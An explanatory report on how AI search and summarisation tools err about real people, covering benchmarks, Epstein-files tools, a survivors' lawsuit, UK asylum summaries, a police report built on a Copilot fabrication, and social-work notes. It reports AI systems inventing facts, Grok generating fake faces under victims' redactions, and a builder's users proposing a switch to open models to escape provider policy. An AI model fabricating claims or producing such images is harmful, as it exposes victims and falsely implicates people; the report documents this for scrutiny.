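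The tests also treat refusals differently. Vectara gives models a set sentence to use when they can't summarise a text, and excludes those cases from the hallucination rate. It separately reports the share of articles summarised, so that refusals of difficult texts don't conceal a poor record. On FACTS Grounding, a refusal would presumably fail. A tool that declines to answer is much less harmful to someone named in the records than one that guesses, so Vectara's approach is the better guide here.

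Both benchmarks give the model the right document as clean text and test whether its answer is faithful to that document, which leaves out most of what can go wrong in a search tool. The software doesn't have to read a blurred photocopy, choose ten passages out of millions or work out which Robert Hale a log refers to. If OCR has turned "Hall" into "Hale", a summary that repeats the wrong name would pass, because the judge compares it with the faulty transcript. A complete search tool is therefore likely to make more errors than these rates suggest.

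However, most hallucinations don't accuse anyone. In the TikTok study, for example, one kind of error was wrongly describing a court filing as "intended for legal practitioners", which harms no one. The rate of false accusations could be well below the rate of hallucinations, and these tests don't show how far below. To measure it, researchers could use real case files with known facts, ask a model what particular people did, and count the answers that blame the wrong person separately from other errors.

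### Asking the same question again

A benchmark usually reports how often a model is right on one try. But people may ask a public search tool the same question hundreds of times in different words, and someone can screenshot even a single false answer.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistent models are on questions that most people find easy. The researchers tested 18 models from leading companies on 544 questions, in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a group. One of the weaker models scored 18.6% on that measure.

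The five best models could solve every group if they had several attempts, so their failures came from inconsistency rather than a lack of ability. If a builder tests a search tool by asking about a person once, a correct answer shows that the tool can answer correctly, but not that it always will.

These percentages are not everyday error rates, because Kelly and colleagues started with questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. They also tested models without search tools, on questions unrelated to archives. The drop in scores when models must answer correctly consistently, rather than on a single try, is more relevant to records than the scores themselves.

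An invented example shows how the risk grows with use. Suppose a tool answers a question about someone correctly 97% of the time, and each attempt is independent of the others. If 100 people ask, the chance that all of them get a correct answer is

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

There is a 95% chance that at least one of them reads something false. In practice, attempts aren't fully independent. With the same average error rate, a model may do one person no harm because it is always right about them, but be wrong about another in half of all searches, exposing that person to a new false claim each time.

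Average scores hide this kind of difference. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested models on reworded versions of the same questions and compared 118 pairs whose average success differed by no more than two percentage points. In about half of the pairs, one model ranked higher on a measure that rewards occasional success, and the other ranked higher on a measure that rewards consistent success. A builder choosing between two models with similar average scores could easily pick the less consistent one.

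Asking the same question again may not reproduce the false answer, so a screenshot or stored log may be the only evidence of what the tool showed another user.

### Errors in reading images

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues found that visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped far less with images than with text and symbols. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

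*HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses in how models interpret images. It contains 2,876 short questions about images, in categories from OCR to object tracking, and its researchers checked that people find them easy. The best score on the image questions in FACTS was 46.9%, but many of those questions also require outside knowledge, such as the year a locomotive entered service, so the score is a weaker measure of how well models interpret images.

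A scanned letter is very different from a neon sign, and models read most printed text well. The best system's character error rate of 1.72% in the Uruguayan test sounds low, but a name has many characters. If the errors were spread evenly and independently, "Robert Hale", which has 11 characters including the space, would contain at least one error about 17% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.0172)¹¹ ≈ 0.17

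Errors probably cluster where the page is damaged, so the error rate should be much lower than this for clearly printed names and much higher for smudged ones. Many misspelled names also match nobody else in the archive, which leads to a missed document rather than a false accusation. The dangerous misreadings are the few that produce another real person's name.

The results on images suggest caution about details that depend on layout as well as text. A reader can see at a glance which name a tick belongs to, whether a line crosses out an entry, or whether someone else wrote the note in the margin. *Humanity's First Exam* doesn't test these things on scanned records, so the rate of such errors is unknown. But its findings on reasoning time suggest that a model that has misread a page won't reliably correct itself by thinking for longer.

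### Why most of the people flagged may be innocent

Even a small error rate can make most of a tool's accusations false if it checks everyone in an archive and few of them did anything wrong. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose an archive names 10,000 people, and its records implicate 50 of them in a crime. A tool checks every name and correctly flags 90% of the 50 as implicated, but it also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

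- Correct flags: 0.90 × 50 = 45
- False flags: 0.01 × 9,950 = 99.5, or about 100

The tool flags about 145 people, and about 69% of those flags are false. It also misses five people it should have flagged. The builder could truthfully advertise that the tool clears 99% of innocent people, but a person picked at random from its list of suspects is probably innocent.

The general formula is

share of flags that are false = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + s · p]

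In this formula, p is the share of people who are truly implicated, s is the share of them that the tool finds, and f is the share of innocent people that it flags. In the example, p is 0.005, so innocent people outnumber implicated people 199 to 1 and the result depends heavily on f.

| Innocent people wrongly flagged | False flags | Correct flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
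| 5% | 498 | 45 | 92% |
| 1% | 100 | 45 | 69% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 45 | 18% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 45 | 2% |

For fewer than one in 20 flags to be false, the tool could wrongly flag no more than about one in 4,200 innocent people. Finding more of the guilty would barely help. At a 1% error rate, finding all 50 instead of 45 would reduce the share of flags that are false only from 69% to 67%.

The rates from the earlier tests can't simply replace the invented 1%, because they measure faulty answers or summaries, and most of those faults have nothing to do with guilt. Still, the lowest rate on Vectara's test is 3.3%, for summaries of clean articles, and a tool would need a far lower rate of false accusations to produce a trustworthy list of suspects.

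The share of flags that are false also depends on who is searched for. Suppose a reporter uses the same tool only on people who already have independent evidence against them, and half of them are truly implicated. With p at 0.5, s at 0.9 and f at 0.01, only about 1% of the flags are false. The software is as accurate as before, but far fewer of the people searched for are innocent.

Checking a lead is therefore much safer than searching a whole archive for suspects. Ready-made profiles and network graphs are closer to searching the whole archive, because they process every name, whether or not anyone had reason to suspect the person. A chat tool can be used either way. A user who asks "Does this record support what the witness told me about the payment?" is checking one claim that already has some evidence behind it. If the user instead asks "Who in these files committed crimes?", the model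 has to pick suspects from thousands of people, most of whom may have done nothing wrong.

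## What happened when the public searched the Epstein files with AI?

Volunteers built several AI search tools for the Epstein files, and millions of people visited them. Some of the tools also listed laws that a named person might have broken. But the best-documented harm had other causes, mainly AI-generated fake images and victims' names that the Justice Department failed to black out. There appears to be no confirmed case of a search tool for the files producing a false claim about a named person that then reached the public.

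### A chatbot for court papers

In January 2024, almost two years before the Epstein Files Transparency Act, a court in New York began unsealing papers from a defamation suit against Ghislaine Maxwell, starting with 943 pages. Ettinger's *EpsteinGPT—built to parse new unredacted documents—earns creator warning from OpenAI* describes an early attempt to search them with AI. An X user loaded them into a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that people can set up with their own documents and instructions.

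The chatbot worked badly. When Ettinger's outlet, the Daily Dot, tried it, it struggled to name the judge without crashing. Other users got answers, including lists of famous people. The names were in the papers, but one witness had mentioned several of them only as people whose names Epstein dropped after phone calls. A list without that context is accurate, but many readers would take it for a list of Epstein's friends.

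The builder soon posted a message in which OpenAI told him its system had flagged some requests as policy violations. He implied that the Epstein chatbot was the reason, though the part he quoted doesn't mention it. The chatbot was still online when Ettinger wrote. Other users immediately suggested moving it to an open-source model, where OpenAI's rules wouldn't apply. A model provider can discourage a tool like this but can't stop someone from building it with another model.

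Ettinger also recalls an experiment from a year earlier, in which a Reddit user got ChatGPT to act as a terminal on Epstein's computer. ChatGPT made up "notes on victims". The 2024 chatbot had real documents to search, which made its answers more useful but also easier to believe.

### Jmail and Jemini

On November 12, 2025, the House Oversight Committee released more than 20,000 pages from Epstein's estate in nested folders of text and zip files. Arena's *You've Got Mail!* describes how Luke Igel and Riley Walz, two programmers in San Francisco, turned the emails into Jmail, a copy of Gmail in which the visitor appears to be logged in as Epstein. They built the first version overnight and launched it on November 21.

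According to Snelling's *Discover 'Jwiki'*, they used Google's Gemini model for OCR and a start-up's software to convert handwritten and other difficult documents. Igel told CJR (*You've Got Jmail*, 2026) that Jmail had drawn more than 25 million visitors between the January release and mid-February 2026. It ran on about $10,000 of Igel's own money, donations and the work of more than ten volunteers. Igel said such a small team couldn't have built it without AI models that write code.

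The inbox is one of the safer uses of AI here because it only shows the text of emails. The main risk is a transcription error. The builders later added photos, flight records and a chatbot called Jemini, which writes its own answers.

Arena's reporter, writing as Epstein, asked Jemini how many flights "I" had taken with Ghislaine Maxwell. It replied that Maxwell was a passenger on 13 flights and offered to display them. That doesn't quite answer the question, because a passenger on Epstein's plane was not necessarily travelling with Epstein. Most readers would still assume the two shared 13 flights.

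Jemini also gave a careful answer, which a user posted online. It said that a rock band appeared in the files only in a 2008 radio promotion, which didn't connect the band with Epstein, and it warned against confusing the band with a restaurant that has a similar name. Two answers are too few to show how reliable the tool was, but this one shows that an LLM can properly explain a name that is merely mentioned in the files.

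In an online discussion of Jemini, a contributor to Jmail compared it with AI tools for programmers. The contributor argued that those tools also make mistakes, but the programmer who accepts the code is accountable for it, and so is anyone who uses Jemini to spread false news. The contributor added that the team tried to ground the answers in the documents and that Jemini linked to the originals. It is reasonable to hold a journalist to this standard, but it offers less protection to the person named in a false claim, who never agreed to rely on a stranger's diligence. The builder's legal position is a separate matter.

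### Profiles that listed possible crimes

In February 2026 the same team released an imitation of Wikipedia with entries written by an LLM. Some reports call it Jwiki and others Jikipedia. *Jikipedia turns Epstein's emails into an encyclopedia of his powerful friends* (O'Brien, 2026), an article for The Verge, describes dense dossiers on Epstein's associates that list each person's known visits to his properties, possible knowledge of the crimes, and laws the person might have broken.

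The last of these was headed "Criminal Exposure Assessment". In a post on X that Snelling quotes, the builders wrote that it "cites U.S. codes that people may have been breaking". They also wrote that the government had a responsibility to fully investigate the people implicated.

Assessing someone's criminal exposure is much harder than summarising their emails. The software has to work out what the person did and knew, and whether a particular statute covered it at the time. Emails often don't settle any of this. A prosecutor would also interview witnesses and hear the person's own account, which an LLM working from an inbox can't do. Because criminal exposure is a standard section of a profile, the LLM has to write something there even when the records offer very little.

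The profiles also included email counts, which can mislead in a simpler way. One entry lists more than 220,000 emails for a member of Epstein's staff, which is unsurprising because that person's job was to run his office. The Economist worked with the Jmail team to analyse 1.4 million emails, and FlowingData's *Jeffrey Epstein's network via 1.4m emails* (2026) summarises the results. Most of the email was with staff and business partners. Most exchanges were balanced, but Epstein sent many emails to one famous businessman who seldom replied. A total count would make that man look closer to Epstein than he was.

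Several executives had recently left their jobs or announced that they would, amid scrutiny of their contacts with Epstein. Genuine documents recorded those contacts, but an employer who looked up someone else on Jikipedia would have read an LLM's account of that person.

Each entry carried a notice that AI had generated it. O'Brien thought it possible, if not likely, that the entries contained inaccuracies, even though they seemed to cite sources. In *Jikipedia Makes Falling into an Epstein Rabbit Hole Easier Than Ever*, Caffier advised readers to be sceptical of the claims until people had checked them. At launch, readers had no way to correct entries on the site. The builders promised that users would soon be able to request changes, mark inaccuracies and confirm whole articles as correct.

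On February 18, the builders opened the entries to public edits. Anyone who signed in could propose changes, administrators approved or rejected each one, and a history showed every revision. Snelling reports that the builders' goal was open editing in which "the articles self-correct".

This was an improvement, but the site still published claims before anyone had checked them. An error disappears only if a reader notices it, knows the facts and proposes an edit. That may happen quickly for a celebrity, but fewer readers would know the facts about a former assistant or a pilot, who might have to sign in to a website about Epstein to dispute a list of their possible crimes. It would have been safer to withhold each criminal assessment until a person had reviewed it.

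### Lines, matches and guesses

Other builders mapped who knew whom. The Epstein Document Network Explorer, whose warning about errors beSpacific reproduced, lets users search for a person, see their connections to other people, and click on a connection to open the document behind it, with both parties highlighted. This is one of the better designs because users can check a claim with a single click, though they still have to choose to do so.

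Another site, Epstein Exposed, counts several kinds of connection between people. Its *Mapping Epstein's Network* says that two people have a "co-document" connection if the same court filing, deposition or government release names both. It acknowledges that this could mean only that witnesses discussed both of them, or that both were parties to the case. A shared flight is stronger evidence, since it puts two people on the same plane on the same day. If a map draws both kinds of connection in the same way, a co-document connection looks like stronger evidence than it is.

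Maps based on shared documents also become dense with connections quickly. *Epstein Files Visualizations* shows 110 connections among 31 named entities from the November 2025 release, nearly a quarter of the 465 possible pairs. The builder warns that some of the documents are Epstein's own promotional material and asks readers to compare every finding with independent sources. Epstein had an obvious interest in appearing well connected, so a map built partly from that material may present his boasts as data.

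A tool called EpsteIn, which appears on 404 Media's *Jeffrey Epstein* page, searches a user's LinkedIn contacts for names that match those in the files. This method is almost bound to confuse people who share a name. If 2% of a user's 500 contacts shared a name with someone in the files, the tool would list ten colleagues and clients under Epstein's name, even if none of them had ever met him.

Builders also differed in how easily a reader could reach the original page. The volunteer archive that 404 Media described, with more than 8,100 files, showed transcripts and summaries without images of the pages, but gave each file's name so that readers could download the original. Tax Policy Associates, a British think tank, displayed the original PDFs in its February 2026 search of about 7,500 documents related to one politician, because machine-read text can be unreliable or incomplete. It also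 told readers that many of the later results were unrelated to him, because it had preferred to include too much rather than miss something.

Some tools also guess at the names under the redactions. One public database offers more than 100,000 names and other details that an AI has supposedly reconstructed, with a warning that they are unverified estimates. The redactions were meant to protect victims, so a correct guess may well expose one, while a wrong guess links an unrelated person to the document. Many people suspect that the redactions hide Epstein's accomplices, and would probably read either name as an accusation.

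A tool that scored people by how suitable they seemed for prosecution would add a different problem, because nobody has a set of correctly scored people from the files to test it against. A score of 80 out of 100 would still look like a measurement, and it would leave out the doubt that a written assessment can express. Someone who disagreed with a written claim could point to the email the tool had misread, but a score might come with no explanation.

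### Invented pictures of real people

Much of the misinformation about the files didn't come from searching them. DW's *Fact check* (2026) found that pictures supposedly showing Epstein alive in Israel, seen by millions on X, were fake. One had nonsensical writing on its street signs and a Gemini watermark. A popular video of Epstein and another man at a party with young girls was also fake. Someone had used AI to animate a real photograph from a 1997 fashion event and add the children. An accurate search tool would not have prevented these fakes, because their makers didn't need the files.

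The AI companies' safeguards varied. DW cites a test in which NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked three AI tools to make fake images linking public figures to Epstein. ChatGPT refused, Gemini hesitated, and Grok, the chatbot built into X, produced them within seconds.

Other users started with real pictures and asked Grok to reveal the faces that the department had covered to protect victims. One such post drew more than 17 million views. Bellingcat, a group of investigative researchers, counted 31 of these requests between January 30 and February 5, 2026. Grok produced a fake image for 27 of them (87%), as Bellingcat's Giancarlo Fiorella explained in CP24's *AI tool on X creating fake images related to Epstein files*. It apparently ignored one of the other four, declined one on legal and ethical grounds, and turned down two because the users weren't paying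 subscribers.

These images combine a user's misuse with a model error. Grok can't recover the face under a black box, so it generates a plausible one from the rest of the picture. That face would match the victim's only by chance, but it may resemble someone else's. Strangers could then believe that person was in a room with Epstein.

A fake email is even easier to make than a fake picture. Because Jmail looks like ordinary webmail, a screenshot of an invented message can look just like one of a real message. People can also suspect real emails of being fake. Some Jmail users thought its builders had planted emails, because certain messages had no link to a government file. The builders replied that the messages were genuine and came from a leaked Yahoo account, and that they didn't offer the original file if they had redacted part of it. They had a good reason to withhold those files, but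 without them readers couldn't check the messages.

### A mention taken for an accusation

People also drew false conclusions from accurate documents. The closest thing to a documented chatbot error is an example of this. Firstpost's *How AI Turned the Epstein Files Into a Viral Misinformation Trap* reports that users asked an AI chatbot whether Indian names appeared in the files, and that its answer blurred the difference between being mentioned and being accused. This is attribution loss or something close to it, though the report concerns a chatbot rather than one of the search tools built for the archive.

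Social media makes the mistake worse. According to an article from the University of Wollongong, information about the files travels as screenshots and fragments, which lose their context as they spread. The article contrasts this with the start of WikiLeaks' 2010 release of diplomatic cables, when newspapers reviewed the documents, removed sensitive names and explained the findings before readers saw them. WikiLeaks later published the full archive unredacted, which put thousands of named people at risk. Some newsrooms still review documents and explain them to readers, now with newer software, as the New York Times did with the search tool it describes in *Epstein Files Engine*.

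The same confusion has hurt victims. Lawyers for one survivor allege in the *Class Action Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Damages* (2026) that strangers now call, email and threaten survivors, and accuse them of conspiring with Epstein. The accusation is false. The files name these women because Epstein abused them, but strangers have treated being named as evidence of guilt.

### The missing case

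The tools have probably made false claims about people, given how they work and how many people used them, but no confirmed case has emerged. That could be because chat answers leave little trace, and someone who repeats one on X may not say where it came from. It could also be because the people most likely to recognise a false claim are those it describes, and many would hesitate to draw attention to it by complaining.

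Serious errors may also have been rare. Many users may have looked only at emails, and Jemini's answer about the band shows that the software sometimes handles a passing mention well. The evidence doesn't show which of these explanations is right. A builder could help by sampling several hundred stored answers or profiles, having people compare them with the documents, and publishing the results. Jikipedia's public edit history could also show which claims readers corrected and how long those claims had been online.

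### The survivors' lawsuit

The best-documented case of an AI answer harming people named in the files began with the government's faulty redactions and doesn't involve a false statement. Michigan Public's *DOJ admits redaction errors in Epstein docs* (2026) reported that the department had admitted the errors within a week of the January 30 release. The department attributed them to human and technical mistakes and to the limits of its review software. By February 5, according to the complaint, it had withdrawn at least 9,500 documents.

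The survivor's lawyers allege that the department left sensitive information in the files' metadata, the hidden details stored with a document, and accepted earlier redactions by other agencies and private litigants without checking them. They also allege that it didn't review some foreign-language documents for information about victims. They say officials chose speed over the survivors' privacy and planned to remove names if someone complained. But copies of the withdrawn documents were still on other websites.

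The survivor, a Californian who uses the name Jane Doe 1, sued the United States and Google on March 26, 2026. Her case against Google concerns AI Mode, a search feature that splits a question into smaller ones, runs many searches and writes a single answer. When someone asked whether her name appeared in the released files, AI Mode allegedly confirmed that it did and named her as the sender of several emails. It also displayed her full email address as a link, so anyone could email her with one click. The answer referred to both the unredacted documents and "searchable databases like Jmail".

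Her complaint is that AI Mode disclosed private facts that were true, so a check for hallucinations would have found nothing wrong with the answer. A tool that accurately reports what its documents say can still do serious harm if those documents should never have been public. Even a careful builder can contribute to this harm. Jmail's volunteers removed some victims' names that the department had missed, but they learned of them only because other people pointed them out.

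The plaintiff's lawyers say that she and they notified Google several times in February and March, giving specific web addresses, and that similar answers kept appearing for weeks. They also report that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity gave no information about victims in similar repeated tests. Those tests were the plaintiff's own, and chatbots' answers vary. If the results are right, though, a company can keep such details out of its answers even while they remain elsewhere on the web.

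On June 8, four more survivors joined the case and the plaintiffs added xAI, the company behind Grok, as a defendant, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Jane Doe 1 v. United States of America*. The plaintiffs want to represent about 100 survivors whose details the government released. They are suing Google and xAI for invasion of privacy, negligence, negligent infliction of emotional distress and unfair business practices. They are seeking damages and a court order. In the original complaint, the order would have required Google to remove the information from its results.

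They are suing the United States under the Privacy Act of 1974, which restricts what federal agencies may disclose from their records about individuals. For an intentional or willful violation, the act provides at least $1,000 per person, or at least $100,000 for a group of 100, and more for anyone who can prove larger losses. In August, all three defendants asked the court to throw out the claims. The Justice Department argued that the disclosure wasn't willful, according to Law360's *DOJ Says Revealing Epstein Survivor IDs Wasn't Intentional*.

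On September 28 the court paused discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, for Google and xAI, reasoning that it could decide their motion from the complaint alone. It refused the government the same pause because the government's motion depended more on facts and the government alone held some of the relevant information. The survivors may therefore learn how the redactions failed before the companies disclose anything about how the AI tools handled the survivors' names.

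On November 13 the plaintiffs filed a second amended complaint. The court then denied the companies' motion to dismiss as moot, because the motion addressed the earlier complaint, and left them free to file a new motion. By mid-November the court had not decided whether Google or xAI could be liable. Under the schedule set in July, the hearing on whether the case can proceed as a class action is on September 28, 2027.

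## What happens when officials use AI on records about people?

Officials can act on a false AI answer without publishing it, so the person it affects may never find out. In a Home Office trial, specialists rejected 9% of the AI summaries of asylum interviews. West Midlands Police told a safety panel about a football match that never took place, a false claim that an officer or staff member had got from Microsoft's Copilot. Social workers have found things in AI-written notes that nobody said. Only the police case led to a senior official's departure, and it was the easiest for outsiders to check against public facts.

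### Summaries of asylum interviews

In 2024, the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, tested two AI tools to save its asylum decision-makers time, which it describes in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Asylum Case Summarisation uses an LLM to condense interview transcripts, which can be 50 pages or longer. Asylum Policy Search is a chat tool that finds and summarises the ministry's notes on conditions in applicants' home countries. According to Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment*, the ministry developed both tools with a company called Methods Analytics and planned to use a version of ChatGPT.

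The summary tool had two eight-week trials. In the first, 60 officials used it, and in the second, 45 did, while 15 others worked without it each time. Officials logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Those using it reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a 32% reduction, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. In a separate trial, officials using policy search saved 37 minutes per case. These figures are rough because the evaluation relied on what officials reported, and the ministry chose offices that were available rather than typical.

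Technical specialists checked every summary before any decision-maker saw it. They removed 9% because they were inaccurate or incomplete, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. The ministry didn't publish how many were inaccurate, how many were incomplete, or how serious the faults were. An omission can matter as much as a false claim, for example if the summary leaves out a threat that made the applicant flee.

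The summaries also didn't show where in the transcript their information came from, a separate problem that is sometimes confused with the 9%. The designers left these references out of the pilot to keep the tool simple. Officials who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for its source, and some said the tool saved them little time as a result. Even after the specialists' check, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. That is only about six people if the figure comes from the survey, which had 26 usable responses.

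The ministry also concluded that the tool had neither improved nor harmed the quality of decisions, after finding similar quality with and without it in a sample of decisions. It didn't publish the sample's size. The specialists had already removed the summaries they found faulty, so the trial couldn't show what happens when an official relies on a faulty one. Without a similar check in everyday use, about one in eleven summaries would reach a decision-maker with an error or a gap. The officials interviewed said the summaries hadn't influenced their decisions, but only 11 were interviewed, and people often trust fluent text more than they realise.

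The evaluation recommended fixing the tools' limitations before full rollout and monitoring them closely afterward. In November 2025 the Home Office minister Alex Norris (2025), in *Asylum*, told Parliament that every asylum decision-maker could now use policy search and that the summary tool would follow in the new year. When an MP asked in April 2026 how the ministry was monitoring early use, Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, replied in part that officials can't use the summary tool to decide a claim. The software doesn't make the decision itself, but an official who skims the transcript and relies on the summary is deciding the claim on the facts the software selected.

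Lawyers working with the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, have made a similar argument. According to EIN, an immigration law information service, they stress in their opinion that the tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" rather than just indexing what is there. The group believes this could allow applicants to challenge decisions in court. No court appears to have ruled on the argument yet. SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system* notes that applicants aren't told when officials use the tools in their cases, which is an obstacle to such challenges.

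So far, the ministry has mainly had to answer to MPs and campaigners. The evaluation says that assessments of the tools' effects on different groups demonstrate compliance with equality law. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* reports that the ministry refused a freedom of information request from the campaign group Foxglove for the summary tool's assessment. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) calls for published findings that outsiders can review, and for proper guidance for caseworkers. Both requests seem modest, given that the tool's first trial had a 9% rejection rate.

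### The match that never took place

On October 16, 2025, the safety advisory group that advises Birmingham's city council on events at sports grounds decided to bar fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa on November 6. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban, largely because of disorder around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam the year before. After public criticism, the group scheduled a review of the decision for October 24 and asked the police to put their evidence in writing.

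The police wrote in their report that Maccabi's most recent UK match was against West Ham United on November 9, 2023, but no such match took place. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, the chief inspector of constabulary, Andy Cooke (2026), listed this as one of eight inaccuracies in the report. An interviewee from the force told the inspectors that it came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination". Some of the other inaccuracies concerned what Maccabi fans had supposedly done in Amsterdam.

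| Claim in the police report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | The match never took place |
| The Dutch police response involved 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders gave a figure of 1,200 and said 5,000 was the number for a match in Paris |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | Someone, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group, threw one Maccabi fan into a canal |
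| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official Dutch report mentioned an assault on one driver |

The claim about the river turned the victim into the attacker, much as Copilot had done to the court reporter Martin Bernklau. It isn't clear whether this claim also came from Copilot. The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) found that some of the key claims about Amsterdam came from a Copilot query, but the evidence is confidential and the committee didn't specify which. At least one error seems to have been human, since the chief constable described the figure of 5,000 as a "professional assumption".

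The invented match can't have caused the original ban, because it first appeared in a report written about a week later. It could still have affected the second review, which the group's chair had called "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". According to the committee, a letter the police sent on October 10, six days before the ban, already contained some other information from an AI search.

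Cooke's main conclusion was that the police had shown confirmation bias. They expected trouble from Maccabi fans and overstated the evidence for it, and a false answer that fitted this view was easy to accept. The force's usual checks might have caught the errors, but some of the report's contents had not gone through the force's intelligence structure, and the commander in charge of intelligence did not help prepare the report. An officer had also thrown away his handwritten notes of the conversation with the Dutch police, so nobody could check the report against those notes.

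The chief constable, Craig Guildford, gave MPs three accounts of where the match came from:

- On December 1, 2025, he attributed it to "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search.
- On January 6, 2026, he said that the force did not use AI and that the error came from a Google search.
- On January 12, he wrote to apologise and said that it came from Copilot after all.

The committee concluded that he hadn't intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence on January 6. It also saw evidence suggesting that staff had used Copilot without authorisation. But it criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", since MPs had asked him about AI five weeks earlier and others in the force knew the answer by January.

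On January 14 the Home Secretary said she had no confidence in Guildford, according to The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026). She couldn't dismiss him because only the region's elected police and crime commissioner had that power, according to Campaign Against Antisemitism's *His Majesty’s Inspectorate of Constabulary publishes preliminary report into West Midlands Police* (2026). The committee thought the commissioner had put defending Guildford ahead of holding him to account. Guildford had retired by the time the committee reported in February, and left with almost £60,000, according to Wood's *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job* (2026). In August the police watchdog, the IOPC, announced that it was investigating his conduct and that of three officers and a staff member. It had not announced any finding of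 misconduct at that point.

Neither Cooke's published list of interviewees nor the committee's list of witnesses includes anyone from Microsoft, and none of the committee's recommendations mentions AI. The committee treated the invented match as a failure to check, which is reasonable, because anyone could have quickly exposed it with a list of past fixtures. But neither document reproduces the query or Copilot's reply, so outsiders can't tell whether the reply cited a source for the match or included a warning that it might be wrong.

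### False entries in social work notes

Many British social workers now record their conversations and let software write the notes. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that 85 local authorities used one such tool in 2025. Parker works for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society and published research on these tools in February 2026. The research covered 17 local authorities and included 39 interviews, mostly with social workers. Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, presented the findings in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar held by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care.

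These tools transcribe the recording, and many then use an LLM to summarise it. Errors can arise at either stage. Legal Futures' *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* reports a warning that LLMs help fill in gaps when the sound is poor or there are long silences, which makes the text more plausible but fabrications more likely. Vision-language models similarly filled in gaps with plausible text when they read damaged pages in the Uruguayan archive.

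In the most serious example in the research, a note falsely indicated that a client had suicidal thoughts. The client hadn't mentioned the subject. The social worker noticed the error and removed it before it reached the council's system. Other errors got through. Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes a social worker who had seen wrong names and irrelevant talk about someone's cat left in a child's file because a colleague hadn't proofread the text properly.

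According to Bruff, none of the interviewees reported such errors in their own finished records, but several worried about their colleagues' records. This is weak evidence that the interviewees' records were accurate, because people can't report errors they failed to notice. It also doesn't show how common the errors are. Councils have mostly measured the time saved, and few have had the resources to compare the notes with the conversations.

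Social workers also vary in how carefully they check the notes. Some read them line by line and save no time, while others skim them for two minutes and paste them into the council's system. One manager wanted to know whether the tools would let staff make two home visits a day instead of one, which would leave less time for checking. In Dumfries and Galloway, whose service director spoke at the same webinar, staff must edit every note before filing it, and managers also check it. Staff in the council's pilot reported saving up to nine hours a week.

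Parker accepts that the tools, used responsibly, may produce notes as good as or better than those of an overstretched social worker. That may well be right, since social workers who write up a visit hours later also forget and confuse things. Testing this would require comparing both kinds of notes with recordings of the same conversations.

Responsibility currently falls on the individual social worker, who has to approve the text. The institute warns that social workers could face professional or legal consequences for mistakes the software made. Bruff said it was unclear who would be accountable if such a mistake led to a wrong decision about someone's care, and asked whether the companies that make the models should bear some responsibility. In the case of the suicidal thoughts, one careful person deleted the false statement, so no inspector, council or court had to get involved.

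If that person had missed it, the false statement would have become part of the official record. An AI search tool could later repeat it accurately from the file, and the same note could be presented to a family court.

### When the person can't see the record

Bernklau discovered the false accusations against him by typing his own name into Copilot. Maccabi's supporters could also find out what the police had claimed, because someone leaked the report to the press. When The Sunday Times asked the Dutch police about the report, they didn't recognise parts of it. The correction still came too late for the fans, who had missed the match more than nine weeks before the force admitted to using Copilot.

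Asylum applicants would often be the best people to check a summary of their own interview, but they can't point out a wrong arrest date if they don't know the summary exists. Data protection law requires personal data to be accurate, but this is little help to someone who doesn't know there is anything to correct. The only reader of a false summary may be the official who decides the asylum claim. The error then does less damage to the applicant's reputation than a viral post would, but it can affect whether they get protection.

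People who receive social care have a somewhat better chance, because they can ask to see their files. Some do so only as adults, years after the conversations. If the council hasn't kept the recording, they have little besides their own memory to challenge the note. According to Legal Futures, someone may also dispute an accurate record by blaming the software, knowing that no authoritative recording exists.

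People seem to care a good deal about whether anyone checks an AI tool's notes. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note taking* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,127 carers in England read about an assessment of someone's care needs. In some versions a social worker took notes by hand. In others an AI tool took them, and the description either said that a social worker checked the summary or didn't mention a check. At the CELCIS webinar, the researcher Jed Meers said that ratings fell sharply on almost every measure when the description didn't mention a check. With a check, the AI tool scored higher than handwritten notes on transparency, but lower on privacy and on treating the client as a person. The carers could read that a social worker had checked the summary, but a real client can't easily tell how long the social worker spent on it.

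## Which checks catch the errors, and who can make them?

The most reliable check is for someone to open the original page and read what it says about the person. Software can catch many unsupported sentences before anyone sees them, but it also flags supported ones, and it usually compares the answer with a transcript rather than the page itself. Readers could make up for these limits by opening the sources, but few do.

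### How the New York Times checked its leads

Before the files came out, New York Times reporters drew on their years of covering the case to list about 30 names and some key questions, according to the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford. They therefore started with people and events they already had reason to look into, rather than asking software to pick suspects.

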